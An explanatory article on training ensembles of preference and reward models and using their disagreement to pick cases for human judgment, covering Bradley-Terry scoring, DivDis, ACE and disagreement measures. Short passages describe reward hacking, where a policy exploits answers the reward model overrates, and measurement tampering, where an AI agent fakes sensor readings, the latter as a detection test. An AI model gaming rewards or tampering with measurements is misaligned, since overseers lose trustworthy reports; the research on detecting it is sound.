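# Using disagreement between learned preference models to find cases for human examination

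## What a preference model is, and why several can fit the same judgments

A preference model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two actions or written answers people would prefer. Developers train it on human judgments, then rely on its predictions where asking a person every time would cost too much. Researchers developed the approach in work on simulated robots and video games. Since the release of ChatGPT, it has been a routine part of turning a raw language model into an assistant.

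The judgments used to train a preference model cover only a small part of what an AI system might do. Several models can therefore reproduce the same judgments equally well and still make opposite predictions about a situation that nobody judged. In one family of methods, developers use this ambiguity by training several preference models, having an AI search for actions on which their predictions conflict, and showing those actions to people. The people's answers are then used in the next round of training.

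### From comparisons to scores

In most of the human judgments, a person compares two candidates and picks the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had contractors choose between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Each choice took three to five seconds. The learning system needed far more feedback than people could give by hand, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict the contractors' choices and used its predictions as feedback. The contractors judged less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

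The usual kind of preference model is a reward model, which gives each candidate a single score, so that the higher score marks the predicted favourite. For language models, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes, developers typically take an existing language model and add a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a prediction about a comparison. Where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of A and B,

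P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives an 82% chance that a person picks A. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 also give 82%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the estimated chance that one beats the other.

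Training infers the scores from people's choices. For each comparison, the developers compute a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if the person chose B. The developers adjust the network's weights to lower the average loss, which raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected answers until the predictions match the choices about as well as they can.

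*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) defines a preference model broadly, as any function that takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that the first is preferred. Such a function need not score each response, so it can represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward model can reproduce that pattern, because scores always put the responses in a single order.

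Once the reward model exists, developers use it to train a policy, the system that chooses actions or writes answers. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process can drag the policy a long way from the sensible text it started with, so developers usually subtract a penalty and maximise

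average score − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from its starting point, and a larger β keeps it closer to that point. The policy that maximises the objective gives each answer its starting probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so the probabilities add up to one. Because of the exponential, a modest lead in score can become a very large lead in how often the policy produces the answer.

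Lambert describes this procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as one of several training stages in current practice. Developers first train on example answers, and they now also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. The learned preference matters most on tasks that a program cannot check.

It is also the part that a policy can exploit. Formenti and colleagues point out that training moves a policy toward whatever answers the reward model overrates, so errors that would be harmless on average can determine the policy's behaviour. Researchers use the term reward hacking for the resulting behaviour, which scores well but is not what people would want.

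### Two value systems, one set of labels

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) use the trolley problem in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* to show how a preference model can fit every judgment it was given and still be wrong about what a person values. A train is running along a track, and someone can divert it to another. The person whose values are being learned might be a consequentialist, who favours whichever track has fewer people on it, or a deontologist, who refuses to steer the train into anyone and so diverts it only onto an empty track. The table uses the kinds of situation that Reddy and colleagues distinguish, with made-up head counts.

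| Situation | People on current track | People on other track | Consequentialist | Deontologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 4 | 0 | divert | divert |
| Common | 0 | 3 | stay | stay |
| Common | 1 | 5 | stay | stay |
| Rare | 5 | 1 | divert | stay |

The two systems disagree only when there is at least one person on the other track and more people on the current one. Suppose the training data come from the ordinary running of the railway, where this hardly ever happens. We can't tell from a thousand labels on common situations which system the person holds, because both predict the same labels. A model that learned the wrong system would still get a perfect score on them.

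One label on the rare situation is enough, or nearly enough, to tell the two systems apart, depending on how reliable the answer is. In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. On that assumption, a committed consequentialist answers "divert" to the last row 95% of the time and a committed deontologist does so 5% of the time, so a single "divert" shifts the odds by 19 to 1 in favor of consequentialism. A second independent "divert" brings the shift to 361 to 1.

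Real networks are not limited to two tidy rules. A third person might hold that diverting onto someone is acceptable only if it saves a net three lives or more. That rule gives the same answer as the consequentialist's at five against one and the deontologist's at two against one. A label at five against one that rules out the deontologist's rule therefore leaves the other two, and a second question, at two against one, is needed to tell them apart. This is why methods that look for such cases run in rounds.

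### The loop and its origins

One round has five steps.

1. Train several preference models on the same human judgments. The set is an ensemble, and the aim is that its members fit the judgments about equally well while differing elsewhere.
2. Generate candidate actions. A search procedure or a language model proposes actions or answers, and nobody carries them out.
3. Score the disagreement. For each candidate, compute every model's prediction and a number for how far the predictions differ, such as their variance.
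4. Ask a person about the candidates with high scores, the flagged cases.
5. Add the answers to the data, retrain every model, and return to the second step.

Statisticians use the term active learning for this kind of training, in which the learner picks the cases that people label. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats it as a problem of experimental design, where the aim is to spend a limited labeling budget on the comparisons and annotators that would most improve the estimated reward model. Disagreement within an ensemble is one practical basis for choosing, because a computer can calculate it for a new candidate before anybody has judged it.

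The idea goes back to Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*. They trained a committee of simple learners on the same examples, looked for an input that half the committee classed as positive and half as negative, asked a teacher for the right answer, then retrained and repeated. When the committee splits evenly, either answer rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. In two toy problems, the committee's error fell much faster with this method than with randomly chosen questions. However, they noted that screening random inputs for an even split took longer as the committee improved, and suggested that constructing the questions directly might work better.

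That suggestion bears on how candidates are generated. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to send people, picking those on which its predictions varied most, but the clips came only from the policy's ordinary behavior. Results were mixed, and in some tasks this method performed worse than choosing pairs at random. They called it a crude approximation and would have preferred to rank pairs by the expected value of the information each answer would provide. However well the clips are ranked, people can't judge behavior in dangerous or unusual parts of the environment if the policy never reaches them.

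Reddy and colleagues therefore built hypothetical behaviour from scratch, in a method called ReQueST, and tested it with simulated users. Working with hypotheticals is also safer, because under earlier methods the system had to do something bad before a person could mark it as bad. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives the examples of a robot driving into a ditch and an embarrassing email to one's boss.

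A second, less mathematical approach comes from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on how advanced AI might take the form of many specialised services. Drexler proposed training broad models of human approval and disapproval on the record of how people react to events, including news, fiction, court records and moral philosophy. To cover what the record leaves out, he suggested an online challenge in which participants try to "fool the AI" with difficult cases, so that its wrong predictions become training material. Because people do the searching, they could find a case on which every model was confidently wrong. In the loop above, a machine searches and people only judge what it finds. This takes less human effort per case but limits the search to cases on which the models already differ.

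Drexler also proposed that a system should ask people for advice when it expects them to care about a plan but is unsure whether they will approve. He argued that an imperfect model of approval should still contain a more reliable model of concern, since it may be hard to predict whether people will approve of a plan but fairly easy to predict that they will care about it. A disagreement score does not measure concern, so if two models differ sharply about which of two greetings is friendlier, a loop that selects cases by variance alone would send a person that question as readily as one of life and death. Drexler tested neither the rule nor his expectation that concern is easier to learn than approval.

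He pointed out that all such models are limited because predicting whether people would approve of an outcome is a different task from predicting the outcome. A good model of approval can flag a plan whose intended result people would hate. But if the forecast of the result is wrong, the model gives a high score to something that will not happen, and collecting more human judgments about hypothetical results will not correct the forecast.

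### How a learned preference goes wrong

Value misspecification is a difference between how a preference model ranks options and how the people it represents would rank them on informed reflection. It has at least three sources, and disagreement within an ensemble is much more informative about some of them than others.

In the trolley case, a consequentialist model and a deontologist model both fit the existing judgments. More judgments would decide between them if they covered cases where the two models differ. This is model uncertainty, the kind that more data can remove, and the loop was designed for it. The models make opposite predictions when five lives are set against one, so an ensemble containing both gives the case a high score, and a person answers it.

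All of that depends on the ensemble containing both. Suppose instead that something in the training steers every network toward the same rule, "stay unless the other track is empty", perhaps because it is the simplest rule that fits. The gap in the data is the same, but all the models now predict "stay" at five against one, so the disagreement score is zero. Nobody then asks a consequentialist, whose values the models are supposed to represent, about the case. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own method. They call the link between disagreement and error "only heuristic", since members may agree on a wrong preference, or disagree while their average is right. How someone builds the ensemble therefore partly determines whether a gap in the data shows up as disagreement or as a shared error.

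The human judgments may themselves be wrong. Random mistakes do limited harm because they tend to cancel over many labels, but consistent mistakes do not. If hurried annotators regularly mistake length for thoroughness, every model in the ensemble will learn to favour length, and the models will agree because they all fit the labels accurately. A similar bias can arise without any mistake by the annotators, when the longer answers in the data really were better and the models learned to favour length instead of quality. The predictions alone can't show which of these happened. More careful judging would address the first problem, while the second requires comparisons in which the shorter answer is better.

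People may also disagree with one another. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. With enough labels, every reward model in the ensemble should predict a probability near 0.6 that A is preferred, which corresponds to a score lead of about 0.41. The disagreement score will then be close to zero even though the annotators are divided. If a policy starts with equal chances of giving each answer and is trained with β at 0.1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of A by exp(4.05), about 58, so the policy gives A about 98% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), which studies how such training combines many people's judgments, notes more generally that aggregation errors too small to notice in the reward model can grow large in the policy.

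Whether the reward model is wrong here depends on what its probability is supposed to mean. Formenti and colleagues distinguish two readings. On the descriptive reading, 0.6 is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A, and the model is right. They argue instead that the number should express how confident a single decision maker is in preferring A. The share of annotators who prefer A is at best indirect evidence of that confidence. Drexler thought that models of approval for broad use would have to represent both the diversity of human preferences and what people think of other people's preferences. It is not obvious how a single score per answer could represent either.

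Early in training, a divided question can look just like an open one, because with only a handful of labels the models' predictions may scatter widely around 0.6. More answers from more people distinguish the two, since the models settle on a clear preference if the question was open and on a split if it was divided. Reddy and colleagues give the labeller a similar test for when to stop. If the cases flagged as uncertain are easy to judge, the answers can still improve the models, but if the labeller also finds them "genuinely ambiguous", further labels of the same kind will add little.

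## Building a set of models that differ

Labels on common trolley cases won't by themselves make the members of an ensemble disagree about choices between five lives and one, so developers have to create differences by varying each model's initialization, its training data, or what the training objective rewards. The methods in this table don't change the objective. M is the number of models in the ensemble.

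| Method | What varies | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | Starting weights, order of the training examples | M full training runs |
| Bootstrap samples | Which comparisons a member trains on, drawn at random with overlap | M training runs, and every member misses some labels |
| Disjoint portions of the data | Which comparisons a member trains on, with no overlap | Little extra computing, but each member gets 1/M of the labels |
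| New final layer on a shared pretrained model | Starting weights of the last layer | M fine-tuning runs, M copies of the network |
| Small heads on a frozen language model | Weights of the heads only | One pass through the language model plus M tiny networks |
| Separate base models | Pretraining seed, text, design or developer | M pretraining runs, or M existing models to fine-tune and run |

The random seed is the easiest thing to vary between models, but training tends to pull networks toward the simplest rule that fits the data, wherever they start. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) compared independently trained networks on a toy problem with three input features. All of them relied on roughly the same even mix of the three, so an ensemble of them would show little disagreement.

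Bootstrapping changes the data instead. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) uses a version in which a virtual coin flip gives each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 for each member, so a member trains on about half the comparisons at double strength. If the data contain a single label on a five-against-one case, about half the members train on it, and their predictions there should differ from those of the rest. If the data contain no such label, no member trains on one, and the bootstrap does little to make the members differ on the case that matters most.

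Training each member on a disjoint portion of the data has the same blind spot and also leaves each member with less data. Gleave and Irving had 92,858 training comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, so five disjoint portions would have given each member about 18,600. Members trained on so few comparisons would also disagree about cases that the full set of labels already settles, and people would be answering questions they had in effect already answered.

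Sets of language models usually start from a pretrained network, which limits how much the members can differ. Gleave and Irving copied one pretrained model several times, gave each copy a new final layer with random weights, and fine-tuned each whole network on human comparisons. They then used synthetic labels with known true probabilities to test whether the members disagreed most where they were most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error ranged from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. Bootstrapping raised it slightly, by an amount too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected that copies of a single model remain too similar. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the network stays close to what it learned in pretraining, which also keeps the members alike.

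One proposal was to pretrain several smaller models instead of one large one. A team led by Jacob Eisenstein later found that reward models with different pretraining seeds made better ensembles than ones that differed only in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning base models from different developers avoids the cost of pretraining, though these models may have learned from much of the same text.

### Many small heads on one language model

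Most of the computation in a large ensemble comes from running the language model M times. Developers can avoid this by running the model once per answer and feeding the list of numbers it computes to many small scoring networks, called heads. If the list has 4,096 entries, a head consisting of a single linear layer has about 4,100 weights. A hundred such heads have fewer than half a million weights in total, while the language model has billions.

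This is a simple form of what researchers call an epistemic neural network. Besides the case to be judged, such a network takes a second input, an index drawn at random, and the amount by which its output changes with the index represents its model uncertainty. In an ensemble of heads, the index is just the number of the head. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, built theirs from shallow networks on a frozen language model, meaning one whose weights stay fixed. The average of the heads' scores is the reward and their standard deviation is the uncertainty, which gives an upper and a lower estimate for each answer:

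average score ± β × standard deviation

β sets the width of the range. The system uses these ranges to decide which pairs of answers to send for labelling. In this study, another language model labels them in place of human judges.

If all the heads train on the same labels, something has to stop them from converging. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, used a penalty that they credit to Dwaracherla and colleagues. Their model checks the steps of mathematical solutions, and each head outputs the probability that a step is correct. The n heads start from different random weights, and training minimises

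(1/n) × Σ [ prediction loss of head i + λ × ‖φᵢ − φᵢ,start‖ ]

where φᵢ stands for the current weights of head i, φᵢ,start for its random starting weights, and ‖·‖ for the distance between them. A larger λ ties each head more tightly to its own starting point.

A head with a single weight shows why this preserves differences where data are scarce. Squaring the distance makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose k labelled examples each pull the weight toward the value w*, while the penalty pulls it toward its start, w₀. The weight settles at the average of the two, weighted by the strength of each pull:

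w = (k·w* + λ·w₀) / (k + λ)

Two heads that started a distance d apart therefore end up λd/(k + λ) apart after k examples. With λ = 1, they keep all of their original difference if there are no examples, a tenth of it after nine, and a hundredth after 99. In a real head, roughly the same thing happens for each combination of features. Labels determine the weights for combinations that are common in the training data, and the weights for the rest stay near their random starting values. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero, would instead make the heads agree wherever there were no labels.

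This sort of disagreement indicates a lack of labels and need not reflect two rival sets of values. The heads give different scores in the five-against-one case because the labels didn't determine their scores there, and none of them needs to have learned the deontologist's rule. The disagreement also depends on the language model representing the case as something new. If its list of numbers for the case is a blend of the lists for familiar cases, the labels already determine every head's score. If it represents two answers by the same list, each head scores them equally and predicts an even chance for either, so the disagreement score is zero however many heads there are.

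Additional heads require little extra computation, but Duan and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off at about 32 heads. Their best setting flagged a step when the standard deviation of the heads' probabilities exceeded 0.005, or half a percentage point. Differences that small were still useful for choosing what to label, although they are much smaller than a clear split in which one head predicts "divert" and another "stay". Duan and colleagues also trained the underlying language model instead of freezing it, and used labels from a stronger AI model.

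### Training the heads to disagree

Lee and colleagues made difference between models part of the training objective. Their running example is a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could learn to distinguish either the animals or the backgrounds, and either way it would fit every label. One labelled photograph of a cow in a desert would be enough to choose between the two.

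DivDis needs a second set of cases, unlabelled and drawn from the conditions in which the model will work. These might include photographs of cows in deserts. A network with a shared body and two or more heads then goes through these steps.

1. Each head learns to fit all the labelled examples, as in ordinary training.
2. On the unlabelled cases, a penalty pushes the heads' predictions toward statistical independence. The penalty is the mutual information between two heads, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. It equals the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the two predictions and the distribution they would have if they were independent, and it is zero only when they are.
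3. A further, optional penalty keeps each head's overall mix of answers close to an expected mix. Otherwise a head could become independent by giving every unlabelled case the same label.
4. The method ranks the unlabelled cases by how far apart the heads' predictions are, asks for labels on the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

Heads trained to contradict each other can still depend on the same feature. A head that gives the opposite of the animal classifier's answer on every unlabelled photograph still depends only on the animal. Minimising the mutual information between the heads' predictions rules this out, because for two heads that each predict "cow" half the time, it is log 2 (about 0.69) whether they always agree or always disagree. If the unlabelled photographs contain the four combinations of animal and background in equal numbers, an animal classifier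 and a background classifier agree on half the photographs and have a mutual information of zero.

Choosing between the heads takes few labels when one is much better than the other. For labels on randomly chosen cases, Lee and colleagues derived a sufficient number,

m = 2 × (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

where N is the number of heads, Δ the gap in error rate between the best two, and δ the accepted chance of picking the wrong one. With two heads, a gap of 50 percentage points and a 5% chance of error, m is about 35. Raising the number of heads to twenty takes it only to about 53, but narrowing the gap to 10 points takes it to nearly 880. Labelling the most contested cases is more efficient. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most experiments, and on one image task a single label was enough.

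Their main test used Waterbirds, which consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the hardest version, every waterbird in the training data is on water and every landbird is on land. The test set adds the mismatched combinations, and the score is a model's accuracy on the combination it handles worst. Ordinary training scored 7.0%, an ordinary ensemble of two scored 34.8%, and DivDis scored 82.4%. When Lee and colleagues used the labels from step 4 to choose the better member of the ordinary ensemble, its score rose only to 36.0%, so nearly all of the improvement came from making the heads differ.

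Other results were weaker. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, DivDis scored 55.0% on the group it classified least accurately. JTT, a rival method, reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels and 40.6% without them. On chest X-rays, classifiers tend to detect a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. DivDis raised the score for patients without a drain only from 0.717 to 0.737, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a test with four small pictures side by side, any of which could be used to predict the label, four heads did better than two, but the best head for the hardest picture was right only 53.4% of the time, barely above chance.

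In a reward model, the unlabelled cases would be pairs of candidate answers, and ideally one head would learn to track length and another accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested only classifiers, so their results don't show whether this would happen in a reward model.

The result also depends on which unlabelled cases the method gets. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) presents D-BAT, a method that tries to make the models in an ensemble differ as much as possible. The aim is to cover the whole range of rules that fit the labels, so that one model is likely to be close to the right rule. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared D-BAT with DivDis on images that paired a handwritten digit with a car or a truck, varying how often the digit and the vehicle pointed to the same label in the unlabelled set. D-BAT did best when the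 two always conflicted, and DivDis did best when they conflicted half the time. Away from those conditions, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points.

In the same study, switching from the best network design and pretraining to the second best lowered performance by up to 20 points, and the best network depended on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from more than two heads on their tasks, even though they assumed a perfect choice of head at the end. Labelling in the last step cannot supply the right rule if none of the heads has learned it.

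*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to avoid needing a separate unlabelled set. In the loop with human judges, the AI that generates candidate actions could supply this set. The answers it tends to produce would then partly determine what the heads learn to disagree about. A generator that mostly writes routine answers produces few pairs on which length and accuracy conflict, so a method that requires frequent disagreement would have to get it from other pairs.

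### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who works with the company Aligned AI, applied the same idea to goals and values. In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), he described "model splintering", his term for when the concepts behind a goal break down. He gave the example of physicists giving up the ether, the substance they had supposed carried light. The earlier results built on it did not all become wrong, but physicists had to extend them into a new framework. Concept extrapolation means doing this for the concepts in an AI system's goals when its circumstances change.

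For instance, someone might teach a system not to open other people's letters. The system could learn "don't open what is addressed to someone else" or "don't read what someone wants to keep private". Both rules cover sealed letters, but only one covers a postcard lying face up on a table, so a system that has kept both can ask which was meant.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested ACE, an algorithm for building a set of models that differ, on a video game. In the training levels, a coin always sits at the far right, and touching it is the only source of reward. An agent trained this way can learn to get the coin or just to run right. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the standard agent still reached it in 59.13% of levels, hardly more than the 55.50% for a crude program that only ran and jumped to the right. The agent usually met the coin by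 accident, and in one level it stood jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

ACE gathered images from 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward, and produced two candidate reward functions. One rewarded reaching the right-hand side, and the other rewarded reaching the coin. A person looked at a typical image for each and chose the coin. After further training on that reward function, the agent reached the coin in 71.70% of levels. A cautious version, which maximised the average of the two functions without asking anyone, reached it in 65.42%. About half of the gain over the standard agent came from having two hypotheses, and half from the person's answer.

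That result is encouraging for a single human judgment, but the comparison has flaws. The company was testing its own proprietary algorithm, ACE, which the paper did not describe in enough detail for others to reproduce. The ACE agent also practised on the new levels, while the standard agent did not. The challenge was designed around exactly two candidate goals, and researchers already knew what they were. In real disputes about values, researchers can't assume they know how many candidates there are or what they are. The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

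*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version of the method for image and text classifiers. Aligned AI partly funded the work. Users set a lower bound on the mix rate, the share of new cases on which the competing concepts give different answers. With a bound of 10% and 1,000 unlabelled cases, the method finds the 50 on which the two heads come closest to answering "no" and "yes" respectively, and the 50 on which they come closest to the reverse. It then trains the heads to give those conflicting answers more confidently. It doesn't push them to disagree on the other cases, and the bound rises gradually from zero during training, so the method widens differences the heads already have.

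Across six datasets, the choice of bound affected ACE's results about as much as the choice of unlabelled data affected those of Benoit and colleagues. With a bound of 10%, ACE beat the other methods when the concepts differed on 10% of cases. With a bound of 50%, it beat them when the concepts differed on at least half the cases, but did poorly when the concepts differed on fewer. On the ordinary Waterbirds set, whose training data include some mismatched birds, ACE scored 70.9% on the worst group and DivDis scored 67.7%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. ACE's advantage was clearer in its second head, which identified the background correctly 90.7% of the time, compared with 72.9% for DivDis.

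The test closest to AI oversight concerned measurement tampering, where an AI agent makes a bad outcome look good by interfering with the sensors that report it. One head should learn "the outcome is good" and the other "the sensors report a good outcome". Daniels and colleagues trained on labelled cases without tampering and unlabelled cases in which some of the good readings were fake. On one of two datasets, ACE came within one percentage point of the best specialised detector, and on the other it beat the baseline methods but not that detector. ACE did this without using the sensor readings from the unlabelled cases.

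### How much disagreement to ask for

Members that are too alike share their errors, but training them to differ has a drawback too. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can learn to disagree about unrelated features, as long as they still fit the labels. In a preference model, one head might score answers higher for including a greeting while another doesn't.

Irrelevant disagreements create extra work for the people who judge the flagged cases. Suppose a generator supplies 1,000 pairs of answers and only 20 of them raise a real question about what people value. ACE with a bound of 10% pushes the heads to disagree on at least 100 pairs, so at least 80 of the disagreements are irrelevant. If the heads were fully independent and each preferred the first answer half the time, they would disagree on 500 pairs, at least 480 of them irrelevant. The disagreement score can't separate the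 useful cases from the rest, because the training made the heads confident about the greetings too. People's judgments would eventually eliminate the head that relies on greetings, but retraining with the same penalty could produce one that relies on exclamation marks.

Less disagreement among the models is sometimes better. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) compares training that preserves disagreement among ensemble members with training that suppresses it, on labels that annotators dispute. Which worked better depended on how the annotators disagreed.

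Daniels and colleagues tried to find the right bound without labels on the new cases by training with a range of bounds and watching the loss on held-out data. The loss should stay level until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, then rise. The signal was very strong on artificial datasets and moderately strong on real photographs, although they chose their cutoff knowing the true rates. Developers can also use the judges' answers. If judges keep reporting that flagged pairs don't differ in any important way, the pressure to disagree is probably too strong. To find models that are too alike, developers need a different check, such as sending judges some randomly chosen pairs on which every model agreed.

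## Measuring disagreement and checking it against error

The most useful comparison to show a person is the one whose answer would most improve the models. To find it, developers would have to retrain the ensemble once for each possible answer to each candidate comparison. With 1,000 candidates and two possible answers, they would retrain it 2,000 times to choose one comparison. They would also need to know how likely each answer is, which is what the models are meant to predict. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes the calculation as intractable for neural networks, so developers use disagreement instead. Disagreement is a good substitute only if the models are more likely to be wrong where they disagree, and tests of whether they are have had mixed results.

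### Four disagreement scores

Suppose an ensemble has M members, and member i gives a probability pᵢ that a person would prefer answer A to answer B. Let p̄ be the average of these probabilities.

The simplest score counts votes. Each member votes for the answer it rates as more likely to win. If a share q of the members vote for A, the score is

q × (1 − q)

This is 0 when the vote is unanimous and 0.25 when it is evenly split. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) calls it the most common uncertainty-based rule for choosing queries. But counting votes ignores how confident the members are. Five members that predict 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 split three to two and score 0.24, although their predictions are almost identical. Two members that predict 0.95 and 0.55 vote the same way and score 0.

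The variance of the predicted probabilities takes confidence into account:

(1/M) × Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The five near-identical members have a variance of about 0.0001, while the pair at 0.95 and 0.55 has a variance of 0.04.

A third score is the average KL divergence of the members from their mean:

(1/M) × Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄), where KL(p ‖ q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The fourth, mutual information, is built from entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is. For a choice between two answers, the entropy is

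H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as either answer becomes certain. Mutual information is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean of the members' entropies:

H(p̄) − (1/M) × Σ H(pᵢ)

The average KL divergence equals the mutual information. In the expanded KL formula, the terms containing log pᵢ add up to minus the average entropy of the members, and the terms containing log p̄ add up to the entropy of the mean. This works only with the member first and the mean second, as above. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* credits the use of mutual information for choosing questions to Houlsby and colleagues (2011), who named the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement. The formula also works for more than two options. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) applies it to a language model's choice of the next piece of text,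 using an ensemble of small add-ons to one frozen model.

### Separating model uncertainty from label noise

Five models can produce an average prediction of 0.5 in very different ways. In the table, the models in one set all predict about 0.5, while those in the other set are split between higher and lower predictions.

| | All five at 0.5 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
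| Entropy of the mean | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the members | 1 bit | 0.43 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.57 bits |
| Variance of the predictions | 0 | 0.162 |

The two sets have the same mean prediction, and therefore the same entropy of that mean, but they differ in variance and mutual information. Well-trained models should all give 0.5 on a question that divides people evenly, and another label would then add little information. But models that had all failed to learn anything about the question could also all give 0.5, so a score of 0 does not prove that the matter is settled. In the split set, two models give A a probability near 1 and two give it a probability near 0. This pattern suggests model uncertainty, because the models can't all be right and more labels should show which are wrong.

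One answer is expected to provide 0.57 bits of information about which model is right. If the five models are equally likely hypotheses about people's preferences, identifying the right one would take log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. If a person picks A, Bayes' rule raises the weight on each model at 0.95 from 20% to 38% and cuts the weight on each model at 0.05 to 2%. The weight on the model at 0.5 stays at 20%. The remaining uncertainty is 1.75 bits, 0.57 less than before.

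Variance divides in a similar way. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, sets out both decompositions. An answer with a 50% chance of being A has a total variance of 0.25. When all five models give 0.5, all of that variance is label noise. In the split set, 0.162 comes from differences between the models and the other 0.088 is label noise that the models predict.

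This separation depends on an assumption about where the noise comes from. *RewardUQ* assumes that each answer has one true score and that all the randomness enters when a person compares two answers, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Some other researchers assume the scores are noisy as well, which pulls the predicted probabilities toward 0.5. The members also have to estimate the noise correctly. If each has memorised a few noisy labels and predicts 0.95 or 0.05 on a question that divides people, the formulas count that noise as model uncertainty.

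Variance and mutual information usually rank cases similarly, but they can differ. Two models that give answer A probabilities of 0.99 and 0.89 have the same variance, 0.0025, as two models at 0.55 and 0.45. The mutual information is about 0.037 bits for the first pair and 0.007 bits for the second, because an answer of B, though rare, would be strong evidence against the model at 0.99. However, only the second pair disagrees about which answer is more likely. In active-learning experiments, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found the greatest benefit from a measure of disagreement over the most likely label. This gives some support for checking which answer each model favours as well as the probabilities, particularly when the aim is to find cases where two models would recommend opposite actions.

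### Why raw reward scores mislead

All four scores are calculated from the models' predictions about a choice, not directly from their reward scores. Reward scores have no fixed zero, so they can differ between models that make the same predictions. Suppose one model scores answers A and B at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 12 and 11. The variance of their scores for A is 25. But both models put A ahead by one point, so both predict a 73% chance that a person prefers A, and the variance of that prediction is 0.

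Even unlimited comparison data would not remove this kind of difference, because predictions depend only on the gap between two scores, as Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. A wide spread of raw scores can therefore come from real uncertainty or from models that have reached equivalent solutions with different zero points.

The problem gets worse when developers build a range of plausible scores for each answer separately. In the example, the range for A runs from 2 to 12 and the range for B from 1 to 11. A's chance of being preferred is then better than 99.99% if the scores are 12 for A and 1 for B, but about 0.01% if they are 2 for A and 11 for B. The ranges make it seem that either answer could be the clear favourite, although both models give A a 73% chance.

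The simplest remedy is to subtract B's score from A's within each model before comparing the models. *RewardUQ* instead adds a penalty during training, proportional to (r(A) + r(B))², which pulls each pair of scores toward an average of zero. With a large enough penalty, both models in the example would score A and B close to 0.5 and −0.5. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by training a preference model that reads both answers together and predicts the difference directly.

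### Deciding which cases to flag

A disagreement score ranks the candidates, but someone still has to decide how many to send to people. A fixed threshold can flag very different shares of different sets of cases. Xu and colleagues used an uncertainty score whose lowest possible value is 1. A threshold of 1.30 flagged 42.5% of the comparisons in one benchmark and 44.1% in another, but only 9.0% of those that came up while they were training a policy.

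Setting the threshold by quantile makes more sense when the number of human judgments is limited. If people have time to judge 200 out of 10,000 candidates, the developers flag the 2% with the highest scores. The drawback is that the loop sends people 200 cases even when the models agree about nearly everything. Developers can detect this by recording the lowest score among the flagged cases in each round. If that score falls from a variance of 0.1 to 0.001, most of the flagged cases no longer involve serious disagreement.

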